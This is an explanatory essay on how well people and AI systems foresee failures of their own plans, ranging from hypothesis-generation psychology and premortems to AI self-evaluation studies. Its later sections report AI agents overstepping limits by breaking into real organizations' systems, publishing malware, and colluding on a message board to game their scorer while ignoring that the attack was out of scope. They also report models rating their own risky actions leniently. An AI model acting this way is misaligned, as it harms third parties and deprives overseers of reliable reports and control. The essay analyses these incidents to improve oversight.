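The same recipe works for any plan, and the earlier example of a fatal fifty-first fresh-water bath follows it. If a cause only has to fit the evidence, the strict search in the pet-alien comment will always find one, so the carer learns nothing from the search. To learn something, the carer also has to require that the cause be plausible, and people's standards of plausibility differ.

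A loose standard often produces false alarms, which are reports of danger in harmless plans. Suppose a search reports a danger for 60 percent of harmful plans, and a plan has a 20 percent chance of being harmful before the search. The table shows how the search's result changes that probability at different rates of false alarms.

| False alarms | Probability of harm after a report | Probability of harm after no report |
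|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 75% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 17% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |

With a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, the search is nearly worthless. An alarm raises the carer's probability of harm from 20 to 23 percent and finding nothing lowers it to 17 percent, but the carer would leave out the salt in all three cases. Even a modest rate of false alarms greatly weakens the evidence from an alarm, but matters much less when the search finds nothing. A carer who readily imagines harms should therefore be slow to take any single alarm as proof.

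### Serious candidates and idle ones

The carer needs some way to distinguish "salt kills the alien" from "baths are fatal from tonight onwards", and can start with background knowledge. Salt water kills many freshwater animals on Earth, and the alien has only ever lived in fresh water. No known animal thrives in its bath for fifty days and then dies from the next bath just because it is the fifty-first.

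Simplicity also helps a carer decide how much weight to give a hypothesis. The hypothesis that one particular bath will be fatal merely because of its number has many rivals that differ only in the number. If the carer spreads a total of 1 percent evenly over such hypotheses for the next thousand baths, tonight's bath gets 0.001 percent. But Goodman's example shows that simplicity depends on the concepts we start with. "Grue" looks complicated to us because its definition mentions a date. To someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "green" would look complicated, because they would have to define it as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". A carer can't rely on simplicity without already having roughly the right concepts.

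Idle hypotheses also tend to have an equally plausible opposite. The opposite of "a salt bath tonight will kill the alien for no particular reason" is "the alien will die tonight unless it gets a salt bath". If each has a probability of one in a million, their effects on the choice cancel out. The hypothesis that salt is a poison has no equally plausible opposite, because the alien has long done well without salt.

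A mechanism also helps, mainly because it has other consequences that the carer can check. Suppose the carer suspects that salt water would draw water out through the alien's skin. If so, the skin must let water through, and the alien might gain a little weight in a fresh-water bath. The carer can safely test this by weighing the alien before and after its next fresh-water bath. By contrast, the carer can't check the hypothesis "Baths are fatal from tonight onwards" until it is too late. Still, a carer who demanded a mechanism before taking any danger seriously would miss some real dangers. People knew that certain mushrooms were deadly long before anyone could explain why.

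A small test is often the best way to sort the candidates. Suppose that dipping one claw in salt water would produce a rash with probability 80 percent if a salt bath is fatal, and 5 percent if it is harmless. The carer starts from the 23 percent probability of harm left by the unreliable search. This drops to about 5.9 percent if there is no rash, just under the limit, and rises to 83 percent if there is one. The carer learned almost nothing from the search about whether salt is fatal, but did learn what to test. A test like this would be less useful for a harm that appears only after a week or only when the whole body is under water. After testing, the carer still has to weigh any remaining doubt against the other hypotheses.

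### Planting known dangers

All these calculations require a figure for detection power, and a carer who guesses 60 percent may be badly wrong. Software engineers face the same problem when they estimate how many bugs a review has missed. One of their methods is *fault seeding*, in which someone puts known bugs into a program without telling the reviewers where they are, then counts how many the reviewers find.

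An experienced keeper could test the carer by writing ten bath plans, each with a danger that the keeper knows about. If the carer spots six of the ten dangers, the estimated detection power is 60 percent. The keeper should also mix in some plans known to be safe, because otherwise a carer who calls every plan dangerous would look excellent at finding dangers. The share of safe plans in which the carer reports a danger estimates the false-alarm rate.

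Ten planted dangers are too few to measure detection power precisely. A score of six out of ten gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 26 to 88 percent. After two independent searches that find nothing, the remaining probability of harm could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 12 percent. The carer would need to plant many more dangers to be confident that two searches were enough.

The planted dangers must also be about as hard to find as the real ones. If the keeper plants only scalding water and broken glass, the carer will score well but learn little about poisons.

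### Comparing two lists

Another method needs no planted dangers. Ecologists use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If most are, the first catch probably included a large share of the lake's fish.

Two people can do the same with dangers. Each makes a list without seeing the other's, and they check which items are real dangers. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real dangers on the two lists, and m is the number on both, the estimated total is:

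N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the carer lists 12 real dangers of keeping the alien, a friend lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16 different dangers, so neither has found the remaining four or so, probably. The comparison also estimates each person's detection power. The carer found 6 of the friend's 10 dangers, or 60 percent, and the friend found 6 of the carer's 12, or 50 percent.

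The formula assumes that the two people search independently and that every danger is equally easy to find. If both tend to notice the obvious dangers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. In an extreme case, there might be 20 more dangers that neither person has the concepts to describe. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20 when the true total was 40.

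Fault seeding has the same gap, because nobody can plant a danger they have never thought of. In 1868, someone testing Darwin's skill at finding rival theories of heredity could have used only the rivals already known.

The gap is smaller if the tester knows things that the searcher doesn't. Keepers on another planet may have learned about hazards that nobody on Earth has imagined, and they could hide those hazards in the test plans. Testing the searcher on past plans, as suggested earlier, has a similar advantage, because it measures how well the searcher finds kinds of danger that were once unknown. But the next such danger may not be as easy to find.

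A carer who ignores the gap will be too confident. Suppose tests correctly show that a search has a 60 percent chance of finding a familiar kind of danger when one is present, but half of the original 20 percent risk comes from kinds that no search would find. After two independent searches find nothing, the carer believes the risk is 3.8 percent and runs the bath. The actual risk is 12.7 percent, about twice the limit.

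## How well people foresee the failure of their own plans

Every figure for detection power so far has been an assumption. Psychologists have measured something close to this power by asking people to list everything that could explain a fault, or everything they could do about a problem. People often leave out half or more of what matters, yet believe their lists are nearly complete. There is much less evidence on whether deliberately imagining failure helps.

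### The missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that won't start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". A group of experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that was missing three of the main branches.

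Leaving a cause off a diagram doesn't make it less common, so the second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". They increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and college students increased it even less, even though both groups could see the category on the diagram.

The mechanics surely knew about most of the causes on the missing branches. They resemble the carer who knows that salt might be fatal but doesn't consider this when choosing the evening's bath from a list of treats. An incomplete checklist of dangers can therefore do harm, because people tend to treat what isn't on the list as unlikely.

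### How much people leave out

Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied what happens when people have to make their own list, instead of being given one as in the fault-tree experiment. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) summarizes three years of this work for the US Navy.

In their most informative task, participants saw some courses that a student had taken and listed the subjects in which the student might be majoring. The researchers used 166,858 enrolment records to calculate how probable each major was, given those courses. A list's detection power is the probability that it includes the student's true major, which is the sum of the probabilities of the majors on the list. Far-fetched majors add little to this sum, so participants lost little detection power by leaving them out.

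In one experiment, people working alone listed possible majors, and their lists included the true one 34 percent of the time. A perfect list would have included it about 91 percent of the time, because participants could leave out any major with a probability below 2 percent. Groups of four who discussed the problem reached 43 percent. Combining the lists of four people who had worked separately gave 54 percent, so the groups seem to have lost some good ideas in discussion.

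Even the combined lists did worse than they would have if people's omissions were independent. In that case, four lists as good as the average individual's would together have included the true major about 80 percent of the time. This suggests that people tend to miss the same possibilities, or that some problems are hard for everyone. Either way, a carer who asks three friends about the salt bath is less protected than the formula for independent searches implies.

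Tom Mehle's doctoral dissertation, *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, used a problem closer to foreseeing failure. Professional mechanics from the university's motor pool and students who knew something about cars read descriptions of faulty cars and thought aloud about the possible causes. On average, the students named 3.43 causes per problem and the mechanics 3.36. Mehle combined everyone's answers and discarded the illogical ones, which left 17.8 causes per problem, and he estimated that 21.5 were possible. The average person had therefore thought of about 16 percent of the estimated total. Mehle could not tell which of the missing causes were plausible, so this figure probably understates how well people did.

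### Why an incomplete list feels complete

Mehle's participants also estimated the probability that their own list included the real cause. If all these estimates had been right, the probabilities of the causes on the combined list would have added up to about 5, but they cannot add up to more than 1.

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reports a similar result for plans. Students suggested ways to solve the university's parking shortage, and judges rated the ideas. A typical student had two or three good ideas, but together the students had at least 25. Students typically guessed that they had missed about three good ideas, when they had missed more than 20. Offering up to a dollar for each good idea made almost no difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the main explanation.

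Gettys and his colleagues think people underestimate how much is missing from a list because they judge it by trying to think of more items. If they can't, they conclude that few remain, but the items may be hard to recall. To test this explanation, the researchers gave participants a few possible majors and asked how probable these were compared with all the others. Participants overestimated the probability of the listed majors, but less so if they first had to name some of the others or saw examples of them.

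This is a serious problem for murphyjitsu, in which people stop searching once failure would shock them. A carer who has thought of three dangers and can't think of a fourth may well be shocked if the alien dies, even if a dozen others remain. The experiment with majors suggests an easy partial remedy. Before deciding how safe the bath is, the carer should try to name some of the dangers covered by "something else".

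The first idea people hear also affects what they think of next. In another of the Oklahoma experiments, participants guessed what kind of place has unusual smells, opens only during business hours, and keeps most visitors only briefly. Those told it might be a bakery tended to suggest other pleasant places, such as a flower shop, while those told it might be a dump thought of places like a chemical plant. The carer starts with the idea that salt is a treat, so the dangers that come to mind may be the dangers of treats, such as giving the alien too much.

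The researchers nearly removed this effect by asking people for a possibility that fitted the clues "for another reason", but only among those who found one. The pet-alien comment similarly requires a new explanation of the same evidence under which the plan is fatal.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Murphyjitsu closely resembles the *premortem*, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein developed for project teams. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed, each write down possible reasons, and then share them. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein cites 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%."

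This often-repeated figure compares how many reasons people gave, as Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*. In the study by Mitchell and her colleagues, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's sentence.

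Even a 30 percent increase in good reasons would leave most lists far from complete. Mehle's participants named about 3.4 of an estimated 21.5 possible causes. If imagining failure had led them to name 30 percent more causes, all of them real possibilities, they would have named about 4.4, or 21 percent of the estimated total instead of 16 percent.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of criticizing a plan, such as listing its pros and cons. Participants evaluated a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and the premortem lowered their confidence in it the most. Lowering confidence is useful if people are overconfident, as they usually were in the Oklahoma experiments, but someone can lose confidence in a plan without finding what is wrong with it.

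A general loss of confidence might not change the carer's decision. As before, a salt bath with a 5 percent risk of death is worth 4.5, against 3 for a risk-free ordinary bath. If imagining failure adds 5 percentage points to the carer's estimate of both risks, the salt bath is worth −1 and the ordinary bath about −2.2, so the carer still prefers the salt bath. Imagining failure protects the alien only if it makes the carer more worried about the dangerous plan than about the safe one.

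Losing confidence also doesn't guarantee that people will try to prevent failure. In later experiments, people predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football matches, or set health goals. Those who then imagined failing were less confident than those who imagined succeeding, but they were no more likely to take steps to improve their results. Imagining failure also made them more self-serving when they explained the outcomes.

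Collins calls the academic literature on the premortem thin. The experiments give some evidence that a premortem produces more reasons why a plan might fail and lowers confidence, but little evidence that it produces better reasons or improves outcomes.

The premortem may still help teams for a different reason. Klein argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning, and that the exercise makes it safe to do so. A team may therefore learn of a danger that one member had already noticed. Writing down reasons before discussing them should also help, because people in the Oklahoma experiments did much better when they worked separately. But neither benefit reveals a danger that nobody has thought of, and a carer who plans the bath alone has no colleagues to hear from.

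### When the search is reassuring

Looking for reasons to doubt something can also make people more certain of it. In a 2002 study of hindsight by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, participants read about a historical conflict, learned how it had ended, and listed either two or ten other ways it could have ended. Those who had to list ten found it difficult, and they saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than those who listed two, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives.

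This evidence only weakly supports a claim about planning, because the participants were judging a past event instead of their own plans. Journals have also since retracted several of Sanna's other papers, so independent confirmation matters more than usual. But the explanation fits what Gettys and his colleagues found about memory. A carer who tries to list ten ways the salt bath could kill the alien, and gets stuck after four, may end up more confident than one who stopped at two.

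The carer's inference has some basis, since searching for problems and finding none is some evidence that a plan is safe. The mistake is to assume that the search was thorough because it was difficult.

In one anecdote, three young AI safety researchers played *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that players normally learn by experimenting. They had to write a complete plan before making a move, and give the probability that each step would work. All three decided that their level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. When it turned out to be false, each of them did the same with a second assumption and then a third, and all nine predictions were wrong. If the predictions had been independent and each had really had a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance of all nine being wrong would have been about 1 in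 50,000.

Three people playing a game are very weak evidence, and a later group that included more experienced researchers did better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had rightly thought the plan unlikely to work. As a reader of the anecdote pointed out, the players also knew that a solution existed, so they could reasonably believe an assumption if the level was truly impossible without it. Their mistake was to overestimate how thoroughly they had searched for other solutions. The carer, by contrast, has no guarantee that there is a safe way to give an alien a salt bath.

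### What expertise adds

If capability is enough to find hidden dangers, experts should do much better than novices in experiments like these. Mehle's mechanics named no more causes than the students did and were also overconfident about their lists. They may have named better causes, but Mehle could not compare the quality of the two groups' lists.

The task with college majors does allow that comparison. Gettys and his colleagues gave it to third- and fourth-year students and to professional advisers who helped students choose courses. After making their own lists, some participants could add suggestions from a computer that stored the majors other people had associated with each course. The table shows how often the lists included the true major. The last column shows how much of the carer's original 20 percent risk would remain if an equally good search found nothing.

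| Who made the list | True major included | Remaining risk for the carer |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 48% | 11.6% |
| Advisers | 51% | 11.0% |
| Students with the computer's suggestions | 57% | 9.7% |
| Advisers with the computer's suggestions | 60% | 9.0% |
| Best possible list | 89% | 2.7% |

The advisers' advantage over the students was statistically reliable but small. Seeing other people's ideas helped the students more than being as good as the advisers would have. Neither group's search would have brought the carer's risk below the 6.4 percent limit, even with the computer's help.

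Experts did better in a later study of fault trees with missing branches. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less about the subject, although they too failed to allow fully for what was missing. This suggests that knowledge helps people judge how incomplete a list is, even when someone else wrote it.

These experiments probably understate the value of expertise. Gettys and his colleagues deliberately chose tasks that students could also do, which excluded problems that require specialist knowledge. Nobody can list a cause they have never heard of, so a biologist who has studied the alien's skin should find dangers that no student could. The results show only that experts have trouble recalling all the relevant things they know, and that their training does not stop them from thinking they have recalled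 everything.

General ability also seems to matter less than the pet-alien argument assumes. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, participants had to think of what an unmarked area on a map might be, and their performance was only weakly related to their scores on tests of intelligence and academic achievement. It correlated more strongly, at 0.51, with scores on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger, although the correlation for a similar test in an earlier experiment was only 0.27. University students also differ less in intelligence than people in general, which would make the effect of intelligence harder to see.

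The parking problem gives the argument more support. Students who scored exceptionally high on tests of this kind of thinking had far more good ideas than the others, and the best of them came close to the researchers' estimate of a perfect performance. So some people are much better than others at coming up with possibilities, and tests can identify many of them in advance. But choosing a carer for their intelligence or professional record could easily put the wrong person in charge of this task. The estimate of a perfect performance also came from ideas that the participants and researchers could recognize as good, so even the best students had not shown that they could find a danger unknown to everyone else.

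## How well AI systems foresee harm from their own plans

People remember which plans are their own, so researchers can't easily test whether they judge those plans more kindly than they would judge the same plans from a stranger. A language model normally keeps no memory between conversations, so researchers can show it the same plan twice, once as its own work and once as someone else's. In such experiments, models often miss problems in their own work that they notice in other people's. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations during tests, and their written reasoning shows that many thought of an objection and carried on.

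### Errors in a model's own work

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) includes sets of mathematics problems in which the same error appears either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. A model has a blind spot if it corrects the user's error but not its own. The blind-spot rate was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, a newer and more capable model. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average of 64.5 percent for 14 open-source models.

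The models mostly had the knowledge they needed. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which would bring the average down to about 7 percent. The models resemble the carer who knows that salt might be fatal but doesn't think of that when choosing a bath. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that training is responsible, because models that have seen few examples of writers correcting themselves rarely produce words like "Wait" or "However" after their own errors. In one set of problems, errors from outside prompted 179.5 percent more of these words than the models' own errors did.

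This is good evidence for the habit recommended in the pet-alien comment, since a one-word reminder to stop and look was enough for the models to catch most of the errors they had missed. But the models could already recognize these errors in someone else's text, so a reminder may not help a model think of a danger that it would not recognize anywhere.

### Rating one's own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied actions that could do harm by having ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes a model saw the action in a new conversation, as something a user had submitted. At other times it rated the action straight after producing it, or in its next turn.

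In one test, GPT-5 wrote code to fix software problems and then rated it, and the researchers ran the software's own tests to see whether the code worked. The probability that GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working fix higher than a randomly chosen faulty one was 0.99 when it rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. When GPT-5 rated code in the conversation where it had written it, its ratings rose more for faulty code, where a check matters most, than for working code.

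In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. In another test, hidden instructions led models to write insecure code, and a model was five times as likely to approve such code when checking its own work.

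A fivefold difference could decide the carer's question. Suppose a model always approves safe baths, but approves 10 percent of deadly ones when it checks them in a new conversation and 50 percent when it has just proposed them. If the salt bath starts with a 20 percent risk of death, approval in a new conversation lowers the risk to 2.4 percent, which is below the 6.4 percent limit. Approval just after the model has proposed the bath lowers the risk only to 11.1 percent, which is above the limit, even though the model has the same knowledge in both cases.

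Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings. The bias came from continuing its own conversation, so moving the plan to a new conversation is an easy remedy. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect. This is some evidence against the view that a capable reasoner would think of the harm, because if that view were right, more reasoning should help.

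The experiment also shows a problem with measuring detection power by planting known dangers. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same conversation formats, it separated good code from bad with a probability of 0.99. A developer who tested a checker only on other models' code would therefore overestimate how well it checks its own code. The keeper who tests the carer with ten invented bath plans could make the same mistake.

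Khullar and colleagues found the bias in every model they tested, though not in every setting. They did not study long tasks, and their newest models date from August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4's lower blind-spot rate suggests that better models may have fewer blind spots, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend.

### Finding hazards by method

In these experiments, a model judges a finished action. A planner also has to think of what could go wrong, and safety engineers have systematic methods for this. One of the most influential, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. Leveson argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed.

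An engineer using STPA lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, the engineer asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, mistime it, or continue it for too long or too short a time.

If "add salt" is on the carer's diagram, the carer has to ask when adding salt could harm the alien, even if they would never otherwise have thought to ask. They still have to answer the question, and a carer whose diagram covers only the temperature, depth and length of the bath would never reach it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. It cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose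 discovery at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

The method is slow and tedious, so engineers have begun using language models for parts of it. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested this on analyses that engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and reported high accuracy. But a model could be right about every hazard it lists and still miss half of the hazards that exist.

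There is no well-established figure for the share of an expert's hazard list that a language model finds by itself. This is a serious gap, because that figure would allow the closest comparison with people, such as the mechanics and students who named about 16 percent of the possible faults in a car.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool and finds hazards that ordinary STPA does not identify, such as a tampered description that steers the analysis, or rules that change between runs. These hazards are easy to understand once the tool is on the diagram, much as Alice could see that her rocket might miss once her model allowed the Moon to move.

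### When the checkers agree

A developer can also ask several models to check a plan, which helps if the models overlook different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares models' answers with a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

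*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models picking one of them at random would agree a third of the time. The researchers found substantially more agreement among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a base architecture.

Greater capability may not be enough if more capable checkers tend to miss the same dangers, as an invented example shows. Suppose two weak checkers each miss 20 percent of dangers, independently. Together they miss 4 percent. Two stronger checkers each miss only 10 percent, but each also misses half of the dangers that the other misses. Together they miss 5 percent, slightly more than the weaker pair.

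The two studies do not show that this happens with dangerous plans. They mostly concern questions with known answers, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so more accurate models could be more likely to choose them. Two models that choose the same wrong option on a test might still notice different dangers in a plan.

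The same concern applies to *reward models*, which score a system's outputs during training and so serve as the proxy in Goodhart's law. Developers usually build them from language models, so different reward models may well share mistakes. A system trained against several of them could then learn to exploit a mistake they all make. But results about language models answering questions are only indirect evidence for this.

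### Mistaking real systems for an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic found this in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Each model was playing a "capture the flag" game, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

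The instructions therefore gave the models strong reason to think that nothing they did could hurt anyone. All three models involved still thought of the possibility that the targets were real, and each responded to it differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same organization in four separate runs. In all four, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic's general explanation is that a model would continue because it reasons that the real company must be part of the exercise, but Anthropic describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

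Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software, and noted early on that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then convinced itself that the environment was staged, because it did not recognize the organizations that vouched for the security of its connections and the date on the computers was in 2026. It published the software, which ran on 15 real systems.

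Neither observation was good evidence of a simulation. The real internet is likely to include some organizations that don't appear in a model's older training data, and a real computer in 2026 shows the year 2026. Like the carer's fresh-water baths, these observations should have barely changed the odds. Mythos 5 also never reconsidered whether it was in a simulation. When outside computers began to install the software, it interpreted them as scripted parts of the exercise.

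Mythos 5 had therefore thought of the hypothesis that its plan was harmful, which was true, so a better search for hypotheses would not have helped. The case resembles Demski's point that other hypotheses can outweigh a warning, except that here the model first discounted the warning on poor evidence. The published account does not show what probability, if any, the model still gave to the systems being real.

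The third, an internal Anthropic research model, also spent most of its run treating the systems it reached as simulated. Later it noticed that a system it had broken into belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to, although Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner.

### Knowing that an action is out of bounds

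Earlier the same month, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the main model involved was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

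Many of the agents had a task they could not complete in the permitted way. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorized message board, where they worked on ways to trick the program that would score them. About 700 went on to join the attack. According to the summary in Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found this motive in 97.

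The agents often recognized that they were doing something nobody had asked for. In samples of 10 to 30 records, METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. It dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, but the agents did not treat the attack itself the same way.

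METR also searched all the records for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, but none sent an alert. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. In its account of the agents' reasoning, METR does not say how many thought about the damage to Hugging Face itself, as opposed to whether the attack was allowed.

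The agents could be very careful about dangers to their own scores. One considered but dropped a trick that it thought would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might ruin its task in more than 20 percent. Many also believed, from reading a published paper, that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never put in place. According to METR, they could have received full marks by submitting answers they had worked out within hours.

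These agents could imagine in detail how a plan might fail and guard against it, much as people do in murphyjitsu. But they mostly used this ability to protect their scores, whereas the pet-alien argument assumes a carer who wants the alien to live.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. The records were so long that its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and this model often took the agent's point of view. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 percent of the agents involved, so it might miss the same problems the agents missed.

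The sample also includes only agents that used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. More than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. That figure does not measure how often agents in general would join such an attack, because an agent that decided to stay away from the board would not be in the records.

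### Would a more capable system do better?

Anthropic provides the best recent evidence that a capable reasoner would think of the possibility that its plan is harmful. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, continued after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that it was not a controlled comparison.

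The three models played different games and came across different clues. The newest had unusually clear evidence, a system in an account unrelated to the exercise. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in safety training as well as ability, so even in a fair comparison, a newer model might behave better because of its training without being any better at foreseeing harm. To separate the effects of training and foresight, researchers would have to put several models in the same situation many times and record both when each one first suspects harm and what it does next.

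The number of incidents is also not enough to work out how often the models miss a danger they encounter. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006, but Anthropic does not say in how many of them Claude came across a real system, or how often Claude suspected that a target was real and left it alone.

Counts like these can't settle what happens when a system lacks the relevant hypothesis altogether. In each of these tests and incidents, people could say afterwards what the danger was, and usually the model could too. Suppose one future system foresees the harm in its strangest plans, while another recognizes every danger that people know about but also devises plans that are harmful in ways nobody has yet imagined. Both systems would get a perfect score on a test made up of known dangers.
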